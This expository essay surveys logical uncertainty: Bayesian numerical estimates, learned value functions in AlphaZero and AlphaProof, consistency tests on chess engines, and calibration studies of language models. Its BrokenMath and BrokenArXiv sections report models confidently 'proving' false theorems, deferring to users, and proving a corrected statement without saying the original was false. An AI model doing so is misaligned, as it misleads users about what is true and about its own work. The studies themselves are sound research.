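Suppose someone needs the area under the curve e^(−x²) between x = 0 and x = 1. The formula determines the area, but no elementary expression gives it. She evaluates the curve at five evenly spaced points and gets heights of 1, 0.939, 0.779, 0.570 and 0.368. To estimate the heights between those points, she needs a prior, here a probability distribution over the curves that might connect them. A simple prior assumes that the height drifts at random, changing over a step of length h by an amount with mean zero and variance σ²h, independently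 of its changes over other, non-overlapping steps.

Under this prior, the expected curve between two known points is a straight line, so the expected area is the same as the trapezoid rule's estimate, 0.743. The method also gives an error bar. Each gap of width h adds σ²h³/12 to the variance of the area, so the four gaps of width 0.25 add up to σ²/192. She can estimate σ² from the data by squaring each of the four changes in height, dividing by h and taking the average, which gives about 0.114. The standard deviation of the area is then √(0.114/192), or about 0.024, and she reports 0.743 ± 0.024.

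The true area is 0.747, so the error bar is about six times larger than the error, because the prior allows for jagged curves and this one is smooth. A prior can also make the error bar too small. If the curve had a spike 10 units high and 0.01 wide between two of her points, the area would be 0.1 larger, but she would still report 0.743 ± 0.024, more than four standard deviations from the truth. The reliability of the error bar therefore depends on the assumptions about how the curve behaves between the points she checked.

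This method avoids the problem of logical omniscience by leaving the formula out of the prior. The formula fixes the curve's height at x = 0.6, but the prior allows many heights there, so each evaluation works like an ordinary observation. Garber's scheme did something similar when it treated "H entails E" as an unanalysed sentence. The drawback is that the method can't use other facts the formula implies, such as that the curve falls steadily, unless the prior includes them. The method also assumes that the computer calculates the posterior itself without error.

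*A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (Oates and Sullivan, 2019) traces the idea to work by Sul'din and Larkin in the 1960s. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2017) gives general conditions under which such methods are well defined, and extends the methods to chains of computations in which each step passes its uncertainty to the next. Researchers have applied the same approach to differential equations, where the error estimate can also show where more computation would help. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) still calls the field an emerging paradigm. The field has mostly dealt with numerical problems like this one, where nearby points have similar values and a prior is easy to write down. It is much less clear what prior to use for the output of an arbitrary program.

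### A learned value for a chess position

The rules of chess fix the result of perfect play from every position, but for most positions nobody can compute it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that estimates the result with a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p_a for each legal move a and a number v between −1 (a loss for the player to move) and +1 (a win). The part that outputs v is a value function, which has learned to estimate the outcome instead of computing it.

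The network starts with random settings, and AlphaZero plays games against itself, choosing each move with a tree search that the network guides. At the end of a game the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²,

where π_a is the share of the search that went to move a. The first term penalises v for missing the result of the game, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from what the search preferred, and the third keeps the parameters small. For chess this took about 44 million games and nine hours on several thousand specialised chips.

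The squared error is smallest when v is the average result. If 100 similar positions led to 60 wins (1), 20 draws (0) and 20 losses (−1), the best v for them is 0.4. This estimates how well AlphaZero would do from those positions against itself. It differs from the result of perfect play, which is always 1, 0 or −1, though the two should come closer as the program improves.

The tree search then improves on the network's first guess. AlphaZero reused the search from an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described in detail. For each move a from a position s, the search keeps a visit count N(s,a), the average value found so far Q(s,a), and the network's probability P(s,a). Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest

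Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where the sum runs over all the moves b available in s, until it reaches a position that it has not evaluated before. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so the averages matter more and more. In the later published version of AlphaZero, as *Chess AI* (2021) explains, c is not constant but grows slowly during the search.

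Suppose that White has three moves, the search has run 16 times, and c is 1:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The search follows B, although A has the better average. It then applies the same rule for Black and picks a reply it has not tried before. The network evaluates the resulting position, with White to move, at v = 0.45, and the search carries this value back up the tree. As *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) notes, the sign changes at every turn, because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Black's reply therefore records −0.45 and one visit. White's move B goes from three visits with a total value of 0.15 to four visits with a total of 0.60, so its average rises from 0.05 to 0.15.

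The next run will follow B again, but Black's disappointing reply now has a low average, so the search will probably try a different one. In its matches, AlphaZero searched until its time for the move ran out, then played the move with the most visits.

Searching helps a great deal. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, while the full program had 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The full program had no more information about the rules or the position, so the whole gain came from extra computation. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

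Silver and colleagues suggested that averaging is part of the explanation. Most chess programs back up the value of the best move for each side, so an overestimate of one position can pass to the top of the tree. If a player has 20 equally good moves and each estimate has an independent error of about 0.1, the highest estimate will be too high by about 0.19 on average. Averaging over a large subtree tends to cancel errors in different directions, but it doesn't remove an error that the network makes throughout the subtree.

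In principle, an endless search would reach the end of every line of play and its averages would approach the true values, but a search of a few seconds has no such guarantee. The program does not estimate the error in Q. The visit count is only a rough substitute, because it measures how much the program has searched, not how reliable the network is in similar positions.

### Learned guidance with a proof at the end

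Theorem provers use much the same design with one important addition. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, described AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A "move" is now a tactic, a short command that simplifies the current goal or splits it into parts. The system's network suggests tactics and outputs a value V, the negative of the number of steps it predicts are still needed. The selection rule resembles AlphaZero's, with

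Q = γ^(−V − 1),

where γ is a number below 1. A goal one step from completion has Q = 1, and Q falls as the predicted number of steps grows.

When a tactic splits a goal into two subgoals, the proof needs both. If their predicted lengths are 3 and 8 steps, the search passes the value of the harder subgoal, −8, up the tree and prioritizes that subgoal. A chess program can concentrate on its best move, but a prover gains nothing from solving an easy subgoal if the other one is impossible.

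V predicts the length of a proof, not the probability that the statement is true. In the main stage of training, about 90% of the network's examples come from proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof has found, and the rest come from a library of proofs written by people. Because the system discards its failed attempts, the network learns how long successful proofs tend to be, and it will predict a length even for a statement that has no proof. AlphaProof handles doubt about whether a statement is true more directly, by trying to disprove it as well as prove it. For problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that asked for an answer, a language model proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

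When AlphaProof finds a proof, Lean rechecks the whole proof, and a further command confirms that it uses no axioms beyond three standard ones. A bad value estimate can therefore waste days of computing but can't make a false theorem pass. This guarantee is far stronger than anything a chess program offers, and it doesn't depend on the network. But if the search runs out of time, the user learns almost nothing about whether the statement is true. Lean also checks the proof only against the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. AlphaProof's own translation system correctly translated 60% of 50 representative IMO problems on the first attempt, so experts translated the 2024 problems by hand.

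AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems that year, each after two to three days of further training on variants of the problem. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two later systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Many newer systems rely more on language models, but some still combine tree search with a learned value. *Aristotle* (2025) describes one that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, and the search in *NanoProof* (2026), an open system, closely follows AlphaProof's. *Reap* (2026) reports that a much smaller model of this type, with 1.7 billion parameters, solved 79.9% of a standard set of school competition problems when allowed 32 attempts at each.

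### Testing an engine against itself

Nobody can check most chess evaluations against the true value, but some pairs of positions must have the same value whatever it is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. They let it evaluate 400 positions in each search and compared four kinds of pair:

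- a position without pawns or castling, and the same position rotated or reflected;
- a position before and after the move that Leela recommends;
- a position before and after the only legal move;
- a position and its mirror image with the colours exchanged.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 to +1. The table gives the share of tests in which two evaluations differed by more than the stated amount.

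| Pair | Positions tested | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large disagreements were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate. A beginner who knew the rules could tell that at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong, without knowing which.

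The rows are not strictly comparable. For the first row, Fluri and colleagues applied seven rotations or reflections to each position and recorded the largest difference, which raises the rate. They also generated those positions artificially, because positions without pawns are rare in master games. A small difference after a recommended move is not necessarily an error, because the game is one move closer to its end.

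The contrast between the first and last rows may come more from the engine's design than from what it learned. AlphaZero's network, on which Leela's is modelled, receives every board from the perspective of the player to move, so exchanging the colours barely changes its input. The design does nothing similar for rotations. AlphaGo Zero averaged its evaluations over random rotations and reflections, because these don't change the value of a Go position. AlphaZero's designers dropped this averaging because most chess positions have pawns, which move in only one direction. If so, Leela was coherent where its designers had built in the logical relation, and much less coherent where it had to learn the relation from examples.

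Using eight times as many evaluations per search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures with an algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to increase the disagreement. Against an engine that evaluated 1,600 positions per search, this method found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. It found fewer small ones because it selected for large disagreements.

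Méndez and colleagues reported similar inconsistencies in another engine, Stockfish. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a later re-test that reproduced them under the original conditions, where the engine looked only 10 half-moves ahead. Stockfish was much more consistent with deeper searches, positions from real games and different versions of the engine. The re-test did not cover Leela, but it suggests that the failure rate in tests like these depends heavily on how long the engine searches and how natural the positions are.

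### How far the engineering defence goes

Engineers can reasonably reply to such findings that they claim only that a learned estimator is accurate on average over problems like those it trained on, not that it is right about every position. They can measure this accuracy without a theory of logical uncertainty. Suppose an engineer takes one random position from each of 10,000 new self-play games and counts how often the network's prediction misses the result by more than a chosen margin. A standard statistical bound gives at least a 95% probability that the miss rate in the sample is within about 1.4 percentage points of the rate over all such positions. AlphaZero's results show how well this approach can work. The Stockfish re-test is also consistent with the engineers' reply, since the engine did better on positions from real games.

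However, the bound covers only what she measured, the results of the program's own games, and not the true value of the position. If the program always misplays a certain kind of ending, its network can predict the resulting losses perfectly and still be wrong about which side would win with correct play.

The training loss also scores each position separately, so it does not penalize a network for giving a position and its rotation different values. A network can therefore have a low average error and still give inconsistent estimates, as Leela did.

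The bound also applies only to positions drawn at random, and people and programs often choose positions for a reason. A search that picks the move with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Self-play training corrects some of this, because the program plays the moves it chose and learns from the results. It can't correct errors in positions that self-play never reaches, and an opponent may steer towards those positions. Fluri and colleagues noted that other researchers had already beaten strong Go programs with simple strategies designed against them.

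For theorem provers, it is often hard to tell which problems are similar to the training problems. After its most compute-intensive training on individual problems, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of past IMO problems in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues described moving from competition problems to research as a considerable further step, because research also requires new concepts. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a rival system, reports that Aristotle was given two research papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and failed to translate either into Lean after tens of hours. These projects ran to thousands of lines of code, so their length, as well as their subject, may explain the failure. Aristotle has also formalised solutions to other Erdős problems, so whether a problem comes from a competition or from research does not reliably show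 whether it resembles the training problems. Someone with a single new problem has to judge the resemblance for herself, because it cannot be inferred from a prediction that the proof needs eight more steps.

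## How well do language models judge claims they have not proved?

Unlike AlphaProof's network, a language model can give a probability that a statement is true. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of the strongest models today are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long intermediate reasoning before answering. A user can ask a model whether a conjecture holds or what a program will print, and then ask how likely its answer is to be correct.

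The best tests of that confidence use mathematics, logic puzzles and code, because the question determines the answer and the model only has to compute it. Many published tests use trivia instead. A model that never learned the capital of a small country can't work it out by thinking longer, so its uncertainty is empirical.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

Before it writes each token, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. Suppose a researcher asks for a yes or no on whether a large number is prime. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 54% and "no" 18%, with the rest spread over other tokens, she ignores the other tokens and takes 54/72, or 75%, as its confidence. This method takes little compute, but it requires token probabilities, which companies often keep private. It also measures how likely a word is, which can differ from how likely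 the claim is to be true. If the model has already written a page of reasoning that ends with "so the number is prime", it will give "yes" a probability near 100% even if the reasoning was weak.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, and most of the studies below use it. But the percentage is itself generated text, and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that it may reflect patterns learned in training, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the reasoning before it. Models also tend to give round numbers, as people do. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidences that ordinary chat models stated were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models.

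Researchers can also measure agreement among samples, often called self-consistency. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If 14 of 20 attempts agree, the researcher takes the shared answer as the model's answer and 70% as its confidence. This takes 20 times as much computation as a single attempt, and if a model makes the same mistake every time, its wrong answer gets 100% confidence. The method works best for short answers, since two proofs of the same theorem rarely match word for word.

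Finally, a second model can check the first one's work. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a testing platform called MathArena, compared model graders with human reviewers on solutions to the six proof problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The human reviewers gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 47.0% of the marks. GPT-5.4 gave them the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%, and Claude gave its own work 58.9%. The two less accurate graders were both too generous, so how far a model's approval can be trusted depends on how accurately that model grades.

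### How to score it

Suppose a model predicts the output of ten short programs and gives a confidence of 90% for five of its answers and 60% for the other five.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of 0.

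The Brier score is the average of (q − c)², where q is the stated probability and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The ten answers add up to 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower scores are better, and someone who knows nothing can always get 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

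A second model that gives the same answers, but with 60% confidence in each, is perfectly calibrated because six of the ten are right. Its Brier score is 0.24, worse than the first model's, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A third measure, AUROC, measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 0.71 and the second scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

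### Confidence before and after solving

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they answered each problem. The first prompt showed the problem and asked how likely the model was to solve it, with an instruction not to try yet. After the model answered, a final prompt showed it its answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The study used 500 problems from a mathematics forum, 400 logic puzzles and, for comparison, 750 trivia questions.

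| Model | Task | Calibration error before | After | Brier score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.366 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.469 | 0.313 |
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.203 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.456 |
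| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.114 |

On mathematics and logic, the model receives no new information about the problem between the two prompts, so any improvement comes from computation. GPT-5.4 improved on both. Claude's AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.50, meaning its confidence did not distinguish the problems it would get right from those it would get wrong, to 0.79 after solving. But its calibration on the logic puzzles became clearly worse after it had solved them. GPT-5.4's Brier scores on mathematics and logic were above 0.25 both before and after solving, so a user would have done better to assign every answer a 50% chance of being correct.

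Both models were best calibrated on trivia, which required the least reasoning. This may be partly because the trivia was easier. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports a task in which models had to answer within a set number of years of the correct figure. With a 20-year margin they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when their chance of being right was 92.0%, but they became increasingly overconfident as the margin narrowed. If models' confidence falls too little as questions get harder, they will be poorly calibrated on hard puzzles whatever the subject. Kale's scores also depend on matching each answer to a reference solution, which is harder for a mathematical expression than for a name, so some right answers may have been marked wrong.

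### Does longer reasoning help?

Several papers report that longer reasoning makes models overconfident, but some of this evidence concerns uncertainty about facts rather than logical uncertainty. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. The reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and their calibration got worse when they were allowed to reason longer. With a search tool, accuracy rose to 89.3%. The models without search lacked facts that more thinking could not supply, so we can infer little from this result about problems that thinking can solve.

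*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that calibration error rose with longer reasoning on questions that models answered wrongly at every reasoning setting. Between the low and high settings, it rose by seven percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by two for a Claude model. Any confidence above zero in a wrong answer is an error, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers. They may also have become more confident in their right answers, which would be an improvement, but this analysis excluded those.

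The effect also depends on how researchers obtain the confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, and could compare answers with and without reasoning for 16 combinations of model and task. With reasoning, token probabilities became less well calibrated in most cases, as one would expect if the reasoning settles on an answer before the model writes it. Agreement among samples became better calibrated in all 16. On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the calibration score of Google's small Gemma 3 model (lower is better) went from 0.397 to 0.513 for token probabilities and from 0.521 to 0.268 for agreement among samples. For problems with a short answer, sampling several complete attempts therefore seems safer than reading token probabilities after a single one, though these models were far smaller than the leading ones.

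### Do the probabilities fit together?

Like Leela's chess evaluations, a language model's probabilities can contradict one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for such contradictions by calculating how much a bettor could be sure to win from a model. For each of 100 pairs of a stock and a date, they gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events the next day. Each event was one of four ranges of return, such as a fall of no more than one standard deviation, or a combination of those ranges. They asked about each event in a separate session.

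In their example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to only 0.7833. With tickets that pay a dollar, a bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and sell a third of a ticket on the combined event. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps a third of the difference in price, about 1.1 cents. In general, the measure is the largest guaranteed profit for a total stake of one dollar:

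max_b min_j Σ_i b_i(M_ij − p_i), with Σ|b_i| ≤ 1,

where p_i is the model's probability for event i, b_i is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

Across 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could raise the profit for GPT-OSS-120B about tenfold, and even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" raised it significantly. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of them were identical across five attempts.

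The uncertainty about a stock's return is empirical, but the three events in the example are logically related, and a model's answers can be consistent with that relation even if it knows nothing about the stock. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared, so this model could make its answers consistent when it was given the questions together. Using this remedy requires knowing which questions are related and how. For unproved mathematical claims, those relations are often unknown, so the stock test covers only the easy part of coherence.

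*Beyond Calibration* by Li, He and Li (2026), which shares its main title with Kale's paper, tested an even simpler relation, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Li and colleagues used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, such as whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. They asked models whether a label was right and, separately, whether it was not right. The average error in the sum was 0.064 for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model run with its reasoning switched off, the average error was 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities and 0.293 when Li and colleagues read them from its first token. With the first-token method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

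These texts require reading and judgement, not mathematics. Larger models may do much better, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-5 passed this kind of negation test almost perfectly. Their own results still show that a model can have two quite different "probabilities" for the same claim, neither coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training models directly against bounded versions of these Dutch books.

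### Proofs of false theorems

People ask language models for proofs more often than for probabilities. A model that judges unproved claims well should notice when it is asked to prove a false statement, or at least admit that it found no proof. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested this in *BrokenMath* with 504 false statements based on problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with given corners. The altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40, which is wrong. A language model altered the problems using the official solutions, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked every alteration.

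The best of ten models, GPT-5, produced a "proof" of the false statement 29.0% of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, did so 70.2% of the time. Another model classified the responses and agreed with human labels in 95% of the 250 cases checked by people. Difficulty explained only part of this. GPT-5 "proved" the false version of 47.7% of the proof problems whose original version it could not solve, and 21.5% of those whose original it could solve.

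Stated confidence was little help in catching these errors. Petrov and colleagues took 16 responses to each problem from two Qwen models and selected the one with the highest or the lowest stated confidence. The largest reduction in errors was 6.4%, for one of the models, and it came from selecting the response with the lowest confidence.

A user who writes "show that" has given some evidence that the statement is true, since most exercises are. The test therefore measures deference to the user as well as mathematical judgement. When Petrov and colleagues told the models to check the problem first, DeepSeek's failure rate fell by 34.1%, so much of its failure was deference. But the models often proved the corrected theorem without telling the user that the original was false. They also did worse, by up to 15.6%, when the conversation made it look as if they had written the false theorem themselves,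 which matters for systems that pose their own conjectures and then try to prove them.

*Beyond Benchmarks* describes BrokenArXiv, a harder successor with 87 false statements based on the abstracts of research papers from February to April 2026. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it can't prove it. The table compares the pass rates with scores on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

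| Model | Olympiad score | Pass rate on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 earned nearly full marks for proving true statements but also produced supposed proofs of more than 60% of the false ones. GPT-5.5 had almost the same Olympiad score but did this for far fewer of the false statements, though still more than a quarter. This weakness is therefore not a fixed feature of language models, and later models may have improved further.

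In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, expert graders found subtler failures. GPT-5 Pro recognised that one theorem was false, then "proved" a different false claim in its place. A grader reported that OpenAI's o3-deep-research did all the work needed to refute another false theorem but still asserted that the theorem was true.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Some of this overconfidence probably comes from training. Developers commonly train reasoning models on problems with known answers and give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess then costs nothing. Damani and colleagues changed the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). As Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe the method, the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

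R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gets the old reward minus its Brier score.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. The old reward averages 0.3 whatever confidence the model states. With a stated confidence of 100%, the new reward is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, which averages −0.4. With a stated confidence of 30%, it averages 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09. In general, for an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence is also p, and it then equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. So, at least in theory, rewarding honest confidence doesn't conflict with rewarding accuracy.

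Puri and colleagues extended this to several answers. Their model reasons once, then lists candidate answers with a confidence for each. If a question has only one correct answer, training also requires the confidences to add up to no more than 1, which enforces one of the laws of probability within the list. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical diagnosis, on questions with some of the relevant text removed, and on short programming tasks. Only the programming tasks fully specify what counts as a correct answer. On those tasks, the first program on the list was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. Part of this gain came from the prompt, since the untrained model reached 37% when asked for several programs. Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for sets of answers.

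A model's confidence before solving a problem and its confidence afterwards need different targets, according to *CALIBER* (2026), which trains both. The target before reasoning is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that would succeed, and the target afterwards is the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence should start at 60%, then rise or fall depending on how its attempt went.

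All these rewards require someone to know the answer. Developers can get answers for competition problems or programs with tests, but not for open conjectures, so they have to hope that honesty learned on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones. Petrov and colleagues got a discouraging result when they trained a small Qwen model on about 13,000 examples, mostly of models correctly rejecting false theorems. Its rate of false proofs fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%.

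### The 722 manuscripts

Language models have produced new mathematics despite judging unproved claims poorly. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of its ChatGPT Pro service. Many have machine-checked proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

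OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and that two others relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only errors that people found within a day and that were serious enough for withdrawal. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. It quoted Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expected most of the work to be correct or fixable but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

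A mathematician who wants to build on one of the other 58% needs to know how likely that particular result is to be right, and she can't learn that from a general warning. Asking another model may not settle it either. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described asking GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about the release. The model's reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". The article did not establish whether the result was wrong, so the mistake could have been either model's.

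Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which would help show how well calibrated the model is. Its claims deserve much more trust if it usually reported failure when it failed than if it wrote confident proofs for most of the 4,000 problems and OpenAI then discarded the bad ones. At least one precedent is encouraging, though it covers only a single problem. An experimental OpenAI model gave no answer to the sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Scientific American discussed with two of the researchers behind it why this was progress against invented answers.

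### What a machine-checked proof settles

If Lean accepts a proof of a formal statement, the statement follows from the axioms, however unreliable the model that wrote the proof. This is better than a well-calibrated estimate, but it requires a finished proof. Such proofs are becoming easier to produce. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 produced Lean proofs for only 17.1% of 41 recent research results. A few months later, OpenAI claimed a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that the company's model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

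As with AlphaProof's mistranslated problems, however, the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Suppose a theorem is meant to cover a certain class of numbers, but a mistake in its formal version makes it begin "let n be an even prime greater than 2". No such number exists, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean will accept a correct proof of any conclusion about n. For this reason, the designers of the 41-problem test had a human expert check each formal statement. They also used a tool that stops a model from changing a statement's meaning through tricks of Lean's syntax. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* pointed out that formal checking can't establish whether a result is new or important, so someone must also judge that.

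Lean also can't help a system decide what to try to prove, because it only checks proofs that already exist. A system with 4,000 open problems and enough computing time for 400 has to estimate its chance of success on each before it starts. With the first prompt, Kale asked models for this kind of estimate. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates were no better than chance at identifying the problems it would go on to solve. GPT-5.4's were better, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its percentages were so far off that a system relying on them would have misjudged how many of its attempts would succeed.

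## What does neglecting logical uncertainty cost a system that must choose?

A system that can't attempt every open problem has to use its estimates to choose among them. If it treats those estimates as finished results, it will overrate whatever it chooses and have no way to work out whether to think longer first.

### Why the winning estimate is too high

Decision analysts estimate the value of each of a company's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the recommended option will, on average, be worth less than its estimate, even if the analysts favour no option over another. They defined an option's true value as the value the analysts would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. Much of the gap between an estimate and this true value is logical uncertainty, because more analysis would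 close it.

Suppose a planning program compares ten plans whose true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is the plan's true value plus an independent error from the same distribution, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the plan with the highest estimate looks worth 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18, on average.

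Its true value averages only 1.09. A plan can win because it is good or because its error happens to be favourable, and here the two contribute equally. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to apply Bayes' rule, which in this case means multiplying every estimate by

s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is that of the errors. With s = e = 1, the program should halve each estimate, and the bias disappears.

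Halving all ten estimates doesn't change their order, so the program picks the same plan. Halving them matters when the program must also decide whether to act at all. If carrying out any plan subtracts 1.5 from its value, a program that always carried out the plan with the highest estimate would lose 0.41 on average, even though that plan's original estimate is usually above 1.5.

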